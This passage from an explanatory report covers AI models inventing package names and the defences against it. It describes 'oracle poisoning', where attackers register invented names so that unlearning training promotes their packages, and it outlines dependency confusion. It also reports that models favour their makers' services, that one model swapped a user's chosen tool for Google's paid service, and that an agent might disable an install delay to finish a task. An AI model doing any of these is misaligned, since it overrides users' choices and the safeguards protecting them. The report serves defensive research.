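The share settles when a new round no longer changes it. Setting s′ equal to *s* gives

s = (1 − v)p / (1 − k(1 − v))

With *v* at 0.8, this is 0.0002 / 0.4, or 0.0005. The share of text that models write cancels out, so it affects how fast the name spreads but not where it settles. If k(1 − v) is 1 or more, the formula gives no level at which *s* settles. With *k* at 3, this happens when people catch two thirds of the errors or fewer. Growth must eventually slow, since a share can't exceed 100%, and the formula works only while *s* is small.

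Registering an invented name lowers *v*, because developers no longer get the failed install that would have alerted them before they published their code. If *v* dropped from 0.8 to 0.1 after the share had settled at 5 in 10,000, the share would reach 60 in 10,000 within three rounds. A harmless placeholder has this effect too, unless it is designed to return an error, as `sklearn` now is.

The result also depends heavily on *k*, which nobody seems to have measured for package names. With *k* at 1 and only 10% of errors caught, the share would settle at 0.9% instead of growing without limit. For a famous library, *k* may well be below 1, because models tend to choose the most common name, which makes a rare mistake rarer still. But in a narrow context, such as skill files about React codemods, the wrong name could be the most common one, and a model might then write it nearly every time.

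Research on model collapse suggests that feedback could also remove rare wrong names. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained repeatedly on model output gradually loses variety, and the rarest outputs disappear first. A wrong name that appears five times in 10,000 references would disappear early. However, the correct names of little-used packages could disappear in the same way, and a model that has lost the correct name has to guess, which could produce new invented names.

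### Have later models learned invented names?

None of the main studies of invented package names shows a later model learning a name from an earlier model's output. Churilov suggests that shared training text is one reason different companies' models produce the same wrong names, but did not search any model's training data.

Churilov's overall rates of invented names show no sign of runaway growth. The 2026 models invented names about as often as the best commercial models of 2024, although they had probably trained on much more model-written code. This is weak evidence against feedback, partly because the test can miss it. If a model learns an invented name that someone has since registered, the test counts the name as real.

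`react-codeshift` would be a good name for directly testing whether models learn invented names from training data, because the date of the original commit is known. Researchers could take open models from one family, some with training data that ends before October 2025 and some with later data, and prompt each to modernise a React project. If only the later models often wrote the name, they probably learned it from the skill files or from reports about them. The researchers would also need to test equally plausible merged names that never spread, to check whether the later models were simply more prone to this type of error.

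Researchers could also use the accidental leak of Churilov's list as a test. Models trained after April 2026 may have the published names in their training data but not the private ones, so researchers could compare how often these models write names from each group. Because the published names were labeled as invented, training on them could make models either more or less likely to write them.

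### Training a model against the registry

Model developers can also deliberately use feedback to suppress invented names. Spracklen and colleagues call their method for this adaptive unlearning. Unlearning removes a fact or behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

The first steps are the same as in the 2024 study of package names: the model writes code and lists packages, and software checks each name against a saved copy of PyPI's index to label it real or invented. Further training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. In an early version without this last constraint, the model's coding ability deteriorated badly.

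The penalty for an invented name is

log(1 + r^β)

where *r* is the probability that the model now gives the name, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and β controls the strength of the suppression. If β is 1, the penalty starts at 0.69 and falls to about 0.10 once the model has become ten times less likely to write the name. The pressure on the model fades as the penalty approaches zero. Gradient ascent, an older method, has no such brake and can keep pushing until a model writes gibberish.

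When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process starts again. This keeps the model from just memorising the right answer to one question. Without rewording, more than 10% of the packages were still invented, compared with 3.9% when the model reworded each prompt six times.

Spracklen and colleagues tested the method on two DeepSeek coding models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. They also tried partial model collapse, which deliberately causes a limited collapse to remove chosen content.

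| Method | Invented packages, 7B | Coding score, 7B | Invented packages, 16B | Coding score, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 67.0% | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0% | 13.8% | 77.4% |
| Partial model collapse | 11.8% | 51.7% | 16.7% | 67.8% |
| Adaptive unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6% | 6.1% | 73.2% |

Adaptive unlearning removed the most invented names, but it cost the larger model about four points on coding tests, while gradient ascent cost it almost nothing. (Ordinary fine-tuning has also lowered the rate to 2.66% in some models without ending the problem, according to *PackMonitor* (2026).)

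These figures come from a narrow test. The researchers trained on 20 prompts, chosen because they provoked many invented names, and tested on 40 rewordings of those prompts. The improvement therefore holds when the prompts are reworded, but the experiment doesn't show how well it carries over to a new task.

Looking up a package name on PyPI also shows only that the name exists, not that the package suits the task. In one example, the training made the model almost certain to suggest `wsgiref`, a module that comes with Python and doesn't need to be installed.

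### When a registration corrupts the label

If somebody registers an invented name before the model's developer copies the index, the name counts as real, and the training makes the model more likely to recommend it. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning, because the registry serves as an oracle, or trusted source of answers. They point out that the process would produce no warning, since it treats an attacker's package the same as an ordinary one.

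Defenders can accidentally corrupt the labels. The same method, applied to npm, would have counted `react-codeshift` as a real package from 14 January 2026. It would also count the 13 names of removed malware that Churilov's models suggested, because npm's own placeholders now hold those names.

Few labels would be wrong on average, since only about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's data were registered as packages within six months. But an attacker would gain most by registering the names that models write most often. Those names would also come up most often during training, so a few registrations could have a large effect.

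Spracklen and colleagues recommend checking the saved index for malicious registrations before using it. An older copy would contain fewer of them, but training with it would also suppress every genuine package published since. A possible compromise is for training to neither encourage nor suppress doubtful names, such as those of new packages with few users. The method already handles ordinary text this way, treating it as neither real nor invented.

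### Which real tools do models choose?

Model output can affect later models even when it contains no mistakes. If models keep choosing the same libraries, those libraries appear in more public code, and later models are trained on more examples of them.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, all since superseded, on 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. In up to 45% of cases, the models used NumPy, a popular numerical library, when the reference solution did not. The prompt told them to use an external library, which may have encouraged unnecessary imports, although other wordings led to similar preferences.

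Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, which Twist and colleagues see as a lack of diversity. But the reference solutions used 34, so this isn't evidence that models choose from a narrower range than people do.

The researchers also asked the models for the initial code of five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. The models still used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for speed and safe use of memory. When asked to rank the best languages for each project, the models gave rankings that poorly predicted which languages they used. This suggests that habit influenced their code more than any judgement about the project.

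Developers may have good reason to choose the mainstream tools that models favor. The Matthew effect is the tendency of those who already have an advantage to gain more of it. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that models write working code more often with mainstream languages and frameworks than with niche ones. It calls the disadvantage of using a niche language an "AI Productivity Tax". A developer who avoids this disadvantage by choosing a mainstream tool also adds to the public code that made models good at it.

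### Preferences for a company's own services

Models also favour some companies' services. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on tasks such as speech recognition and measured their preferences with the Gini index, which is zero if a model uses every provider equally often and approaches one if a single provider dominates. The median was 0.80. A model choosing among ten providers would score 0.80 if it used one of them 90% of the time and split the rest equally among the other nine.

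The models favoured Google and Amazon in more scenarios than any other provider. DeepSeek-V2.5 used a Google service in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs. Models also sometimes replaced a service the user had already chosen. When one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool, the model returned a program that used Google's paid service instead.

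Popular services appear more often in everyone's training data, so a high Gini index doesn't prove that a model favours its own maker. To account for this, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave 20 programming scenarios to ten models whose makers sell suitable services or have close ties to a company that does, and to three comparison models without such ties. They then took the rate at which a company's own model chose its services and subtracted the rate for the comparison models.

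| Model | Company | Extra preference, single answers | Extra preference, agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 points | +30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI and Microsoft | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |

Six of the ten models showed a clear preference in single answers. In the agent tasks, each model wrote a ten-file project, and all seven tested models with ties to a company favoured that company's services.

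An early choice of provider often carried over to unrelated parts of a project. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, it chose Google 90.3% of the time in four later files that had different purposes and could have used any provider. This may partly be ordinary consistency, since developers also like to keep a project with one provider. But four of the five models that the researchers could compare stayed with their own company 30 to 47 percentage points more often than the comparison models did after the same first choice.

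Catal and colleagues measured what the models chose but not why, so the results don't show that any company trained its model to promote its own services. Both studies of providers also examined only the generated code, so they don't show how much of it developers keep or whether it makes the next generation of models more biased.

### What agents use in existing projects

Agents appear to use a much wider range of libraries when they contribute to real projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents in four languages and found 3,988 different external libraries. This is strong evidence that agents can work with far more than a few dozen well-known packages.

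Much of the variety in the libraries that agents import comes from earlier human decisions, because an agent that edits an existing project will usually import the libraries the project already uses. The packages that agents add to a project are better evidence of what they prefer, because adding a package is closer to a free choice. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 additions of 1,119 different packages. These additions are still varied, although a few pull requests that set up whole new projects account for much of the variety.

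Twist and Zhang found that only 1.3% of the agent pull requests they studied added a package. This would limit agents' influence on which libraries become popular, but the figure may be too low. Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions in what appears to be the same collection of pull requests. Twist and Zhang also found new packages in only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which is surprisingly few for languages whose developers rely heavily on small packages. They did not study whether agents add invented packages, which they left to future work.

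### Do developers avoid changes that models don't know about?

Some programmers argue that models make interfaces harder to change, because a model will keep writing the old version. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, for example, `torch.lstsq` replaced `torch.gels` in 2019, and `torch.linalg.lstsq` replaced `torch.lstsq` in 2021. A model trained on public code may have all three names in its training data and can produce an outdated one.

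Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI* (2026) presents stability as an advantage for this reason. The programming language Elixir reached version 1.0 in 2014 and is still on version 1, so code and tutorials from the past decade still work and don't confuse models. The post's author, José Valim, created Elixir and has an interest in promoting it. Elixir's stability predates the use of models to write code, so it can't be a response to them.

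vale.rocks' *AI is stifling tech adoption* (2025) makes a related argument about new features, which developers may ignore because models don't suggest them. *LLMs and the Ossification of APIs* adds that an unusual design can feel wrong to a programmer when the assistant fails to complete it. These are opinions based on experience, not measurements. There seems to be no documented case of a maintainer who cancelled a planned change because models knew the old version, and some, such as Google with its Gemini SDKs, have gone ahead regardless.

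The problem may also be shrinking. Willison (2026), in *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, writes that models once gave much better help with popular languages than with obscure ones, but that the latest coding agents get excellent results even with Willison's own brand-new tools when first told to read each tool's help text. This works when the user has already chosen the tool, but if the agent chooses, a new tool still has to compete with those in the model's training data.

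## Which defences work, and what does each one miss?

Before a program runs, the model's developer can make invented names less likely, the assistant can look up each name, the installer can reject it, and the registry can prevent strangers from claiming it. Most published tests measure only whether a name exists, so they provide little evidence of how well a defence protects against names that attackers have already registered.

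### Letting the model write only registered names

The strictest defence works while the model is writing. *PackMonitor* describes a filter that switches on only when the model writes `pip install` in a code block. The filter then checks every possible next token against a list of the 706,618 names on PyPI, and sets a token's probability to zero if no listed name starts with the characters written so far plus that token. After `scikit-`, for example, the model can continue with `learn` or `image`, because both lead to real packages. It can end the name only when the characters form a complete name on the list.

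In tests without the filter, five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters invented 3.3% to 8.4% of the packages. With the filter, they invented none, but answers took 7% to 28% longer, an increase of 0.06 to 0.58 seconds. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse in a separate comparison, where it left some invented names and cut DeepSeek-Coder's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, from 73% to 46%.

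The filter guarantees only that a name is on the list. PyPI's list includes `sklearn`, which now only returns an error, and it would include any package an attacker had uploaded. When the filter blocks the model's first choice, the model has to finish with another real name, which may belong to an unrelated package. The tests didn't measure how often this happens. HumanEval scores stayed the same with the filter on, but those exercises rarely call for an install command, so the filter rarely applied.

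The filter also misses import statements, lists of required packages in project files, and most of what a coding agent does. Someone who uses a model through a company's app can't add the filter. It is most useful to an organisation that runs its own model and replaces PyPI's list with a shorter one of approved packages, because the shorter list would keep out attackers' packages too.

### Editing the model

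Changing the model itself can affect every answer, including those without an install command. Adaptive unlearning does this with further training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, changed a much smaller part of the model. They found the five weight matrices (tables of parameters) that most affected how likely it was to output an invented name rather than a real one, and trained a small adjustment to each. The training used 50 prompts and aimed to keep the real names, suppress the invented ones and leave other text unchanged. It took under two minutes and produced a 731-kilobyte file.

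The researchers then tested three edited models on new prompts, all chosen because they had often led to invented names.

| Task | Invented packages before | Invented packages after |
|---|---|---|
| List useful packages | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| Write install commands | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| Write a complete program | 26.2% | 22.8% |

The edit worked best on the task used to train it and only slightly improved complete programs, which are what developers usually want. Scores on HumanEval changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

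Liu and colleagues also show that a low rate of invented names can be misleading. After full fine-tuning on the same 50 prompts, Llama 3.1 invented no packages in its install commands, but it didn't name any real ones either. Any test of a defence should also report how many real packages the model still recommends.

### Looking names up and asking again

Other defences leave the model unchanged. Retrieval searches a registry for suitable packages and adds them to the prompt. Self-checking has the model review and correct its own answer. Decoding methods change how the next token is chosen.

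Djire and colleagues compared seven such defences in August 2026, using eight small models and four languages. Retrieval did best in Python, cutting the rate of invented packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. The table below gives every model equal weight, which lowers the starting rate for Python to 22.2%.

| Average share of packages invented | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% |
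| Retrieval | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| Self-checking, up to five rounds | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| Always choosing the likeliest token | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% |
| Nudging: a second model steps in when the first is unsure | 18.9% | 18.5% | 33.0% | 35.7% |
| Contrastive decoding: favouring what a larger model prefers more than a smaller one does | 24.4% | 24.8% | 33.5% | 36.5% |
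| DoLa: comparing a model's early and late layers | 32.3% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding: DoLa at selected tokens | 27.6% | 29.3% | 39.3% | 39.0% |

Retrieval made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect that the npm search index or its settings caused this, which suggests that anyone adding retrieval should test it separately for each language.

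The results in the other three languages may overstate how much retrieval helps. The researchers wrote the prompts from the descriptions of popular packages and then searched the registries that contain those packages, so the search could often find the package a prompt was based on. Real users' requests won't match the descriptions as closely. In the *PackMonitor* tests, which used different prompts, retrieval lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate only from 8.4% to 5.8% and slightly raised Qwen2.5-Coder's.

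Three decoding methods raised the average rate of invented Python packages, but the effect varied widely between models. With DoLa, the two DeepSeek models invented 87% and 79% of their Python packages, while the average for the other six fell from 21.6% to 15.3%. The researchers used the same settings for every model, so better tuning might have prevented the worst results. Always choosing the most likely token is the easiest option, since it needs no search or second model, and it lowered the average rate in all four languages.

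Some defences also made the models name fewer packages. With nudging, the eight models together named less than a quarter as many Python packages as before.

Djire and colleagues then told the models to install packages that don't exist. Without a defence, the share of invented Python packages from Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) rose from 12% on ordinary prompts to 77%. Retrieval cut this to 11%. Either retrieval or self-checking gave the best result in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. But in Ruby, no defence brought any model below 55%.

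A program can also look up each name and ask the model to try again if one looks wrong. Raj and Sahu did this with Llama 3.1 8B on 300 prompts. Their tool flagged 114 of the first answers, and a second attempt fixed 28. It sent 85 of the remaining cases to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which fixed only 14. The two models often invented the same names, so a model from another company might be a better backup, though Raj and Sahu didn't test one.

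### When the name already exists

Park warns that a registry lookup can give a false sense of security, because it can't catch a name that an attacker has registered. The installer would reject an unregistered name anyway. The lookup saves a failed install and may keep the name out of a project, but it adds no protection against malware.

Some detectors therefore also examine the package's metadata, such as its age, number of releases, author, downloads and links. Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten features, eight from the name and two from the metadata. Two features did most of the work: whether PyPI listed a maintainer and whether the package linked to GitHub. A one-line rule that flagged a package if either was missing did as well as the classifier. (The test had few invented names, between 2 and 12 for each model.)

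Half of the 179 warnings from Raj and Sahu's tool involved registered names. Raj and Sahu present these as squatted names or low-quality imitations, but acknowledge that they haven't checked which are legitimate.

Many of the 90 warnings about registered names were probably false. The name `pil` accounts for 36 of them. Programs that use Pillow, a popular image library, correctly import it as `PIL`. The tool has a table for translating import names but uses it only when a name is missing from PyPI. Because `pil` is on PyPI, the tool checked that package instead of Pillow. Five other import names of well-known libraries account for another 18 warnings. A better tool would treat `import PIL` as correct and still warn about `pip install pil`.

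In June 2026, Hillah and colleagues built a detector that gives each warning a probability, so a company can block some packages and send others to a person for review. A missing name gets 98%, while a package less than 180 days old that lists no author gets 30%.

The 30% is a judgement, not a measurement. The detector starts as though it had already seen ten such packages, three of them bad. After *s* confirmed bad packages and *f* false alarms, the probability becomes

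(3 + s) / (10 + s + f)

Twenty false alarms in a row would lower it to 3/30, or 10%. This lets a rough guess give way quickly to experience.

In the test, the metadata rules added ten warnings to those from the registry lookup. All ten were about two young packages that the prompts had mentioned by name, and nobody has shown that either is malicious. The study labelled names as good or bad according to whether they existed, so it couldn't measure how many malicious packages the detector would catch.

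Metadata rules can wrongly flag honest developers' packages, since a new package by an unknown author looks much like an attacker's. Raj and Sahu expect their classifier to misjudge such packages for months after publication. Attackers can also add an author and a GitHub link to look legitimate, and the publisher of `events-channel` forged a long development history. The date the registry first received a package is harder to fake, but an attacker can wait until the package is no longer new.

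### How many warnings are false?

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when bad packages are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of bad packages and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If *b* is the share of packages that are bad, the share of warnings that are correct is

0.95b / (0.95b + 0.02(1 − b))

For 100,000 packages, this gives the following results.

| Bad packages | Bad packages caught | False alarms | Warnings that are correct |
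|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (1 in 20) | 4,750 | 1,900 | 71% |
| 100 (1 in 1,000) | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 10 (1 in 10,000) | 9 or 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

The first row resembles a test built from prompts that lead models to invent package names. The last row is probably closer to ordinary work, if "bad" means an attacker's package and not just a name that doesn't exist. If each warning took five minutes to check, staff would spend about 167 hours on false alarms to catch nine or ten malicious packages. After a few hundred false alarms, they would probably start approving packages without checking them.

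In the last row, half the warnings would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one good package in 10,500. None of the tests described here is large enough to show that a detector is that accurate.

The ordinary programs in the test by Hillah and colleagues contained no invented names, so any warning about a missing package in them would have been false. With the prompts about obscure libraries included, 73% of the registry-based detector's warnings about Claude Sonnet 4.6's code were correct, compared with at least 97% for the other five models. Claude had the fewest programs with invented names, 24 of 289, but that explains only part of the difference, because nearly all of the detector's false alarms also came from Claude's code.

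A company can avoid most false alarms by checking a package only the first time anyone there asks for it. If the 100,000 installations include 500 packages that are new to the company, a 2% error rate produces about ten false alarms. The rate may be higher for these packages, since many will be young or obscure, but a person can still review every warning.

### Waiting before installing a new release

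Package managers can refuse any version that is less than a few days old. The JavaScript package manager pnpm added a setting for this in September 2025, and uv, a Python installer, can ignore releases after a chosen date. The delay gives security companies time to scan a new package and registries time to remove it.

How much it helps to delay installing new releases depends on how quickly someone finds the malware. If registries removed half of the remaining malicious packages every two days, a seven-day delay would avoid 91% of them. If removing half took 30 days, the same delay would avoid only 15%. Hijacked versions of popular packages are closer to the first case, while packages under invented names may be closer to the second. Automatic scanners could find malware sooner, but an attacker can also register an invented name weeks before anyone installs the package, so the delay would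 already be over.

The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to make exceptions. An agent shouldn't be able to make exceptions by itself, because it may turn off the delay to finish its task.

Blocking installation scripts, which npm users can do with a setting, stops some malware from running during installation, but the rest of the package can still run when the program imports it. Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to passwords or the company's network, limits the damage if every earlier defence fails. The sandbox doesn't protect the finished program, which will still contain the malicious package when the company runs it elsewhere.

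### Private registries that fall back to the public one

Many companies run a private registry for their own code. It can also store copies of approved public packages. If it contains everything a project needs, an invented name produces an error even when an attacker has registered that name on PyPI or npm.

Many private registries forward requests for packages they don't have to the public registry. If the public registry has a package with that name, the agent installs it. In that case the private registry gives no protection, and it makes a stranger's package look approved.

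| Requested name | Private registry alone | With fallback to the public registry |
|---|---|---|
| An approved package | Installs the approved copy | Usually installs the approved copy |
| An invented name that nobody has registered | Error | Error |
| An invented name that an attacker has registered | Error | Installs the attacker's package |
| A company package whose name an attacker has copied | Installs the company's package | May install the attacker's package |

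The last row is dependency confusion, which relies on a very high version number. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described how he had used this method to run code at more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. He earned over $130,000 in rewards for the work. Python's pip has the same weakness when a user adds a second registry with the `--extra-index-url` option, because it gives both registries equal priority and normally picks the highest version.

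Models could make such attacks easier. A model trained on leaked code, or by the company on its own code, could reveal private names to outsiders. It could also guess a private name from the company's naming pattern. No documented attack has worked this way.

The safest solution is to turn off the fallback and add public packages only after approval, but this takes staff time and slows developers down. An easier one is to reserve a prefix for the company's packages, such as an npm scope, and send every request with that prefix only to the private registry. This prevents dependency confusion for those packages but leaves the third row unchanged, because an invented public name won't have the prefix.

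### What registries can block

A registry can protect all of its users, including those who have never heard of the problem. PyPI and npm already refuse many names, but they can't block every invented one, because there are too many and some would be good names for real packages. Blocking a short list could still help a lot, because the universal names accounted for 42% of all occurrences of invented names in Churilov's test.

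Names that have been used for malware should also have lasting protection, and npm's placeholders already provide it for 13 of the names in Churilov's test. Another 15 names that models suggested belonged to npm packages that were no longer published, and two of those had malware records.

On GitHub, attackers can register account names that nobody holds. In 2018 GitHub began retiring the names of some popular projects after their owners renamed or deleted their accounts, so that nobody else could take those names over. This doesn't help when the account never existed. In that case, it is better to make agents search for a repository before fetching it.

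Registries could use their logs of requests for packages that don't exist to choose which names to block. A name that thousands of computers request each month is more urgent to block than one that a model wrote once in a test. But publishing these logs would tell attackers which names to register. It would also expose companies' private package names, since badly configured tools request them from the public registry. Registry staff can use the logs privately with much less risk.

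If the registry doesn't block a name, someone else has to reserve it. Registration is free, but the holder has to keep the account secure for years, answer questions and decide what the package should do. So far, volunteers such as the scikit-learn team and security companies such as Aikido, which gains publicity from its research, have done this work, though nobody has a duty to. PyPI's 2018 naming policy even treats an empty package as name squatting and a reason for removal.

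The registry is the better holder for most invented names. A placeholder that gets thousands of downloads a month is a valuable target, and an attacker who took over the holder's account could replace it with malware. A registry can block the name instead, which leaves no holder's account to take over. Where an invented name clearly refers to one real package, that package's developers are also a good choice, because they can write an error message that points users to the real package.

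### What happened to the names disclosed in April 2026

Churilov sent the April list to PyPI and Socket but not to npm. npm's security address no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site sent researchers to a bug-bounty programme that didn't suit this kind of disclosure.

PyPI's team didn't identify the 41 names that its rules left open to registration, and in November Churilov was still asking for the list. Socket reviewed the 18 npm names and found that outsiders could register 12. Of the other six, four were in Ember's scope, one was already a published package and one was an npm placeholder. Churilov's paper doesn't report that PyPI later blocked the 41 names or that anyone reserved the 12.

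The disclosure also helped find errors. Churilov later confirmed only 88 of the 121 Python names in the April data, and 16 of the 18 npm names. The two rejected npm names were the published package and the placeholder that Socket had already found.

Keeping lists of invented names secret gives limited protection, because anyone can make a new one. Churilov paid $11.11 for 39,969 answers from DeepSeek V3.2, and those answers included all 104 of the names that every tested model invented. An attacker who used only that model wouldn't know which names the other models also invented, so the finished list would still save some work.

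The accidental leak of Churilov's list had no visible effect on registrations, but that is only weak evidence that prominent publication would be safe.

Publishing the package names that models invent would help companies check their code and let other researchers test the results, but most of this benefit doesn't require a public list. The latest version of Churilov's paper prints only names in scopes that belong to someone else, and verified researchers can request the models' raw answers. Researchers can give the full list to the registries first and publish each name once a registry has blocked it or a trustworthy holder has claimed it. Registries need an address for these reports and should tell researchers which names they have blocked.
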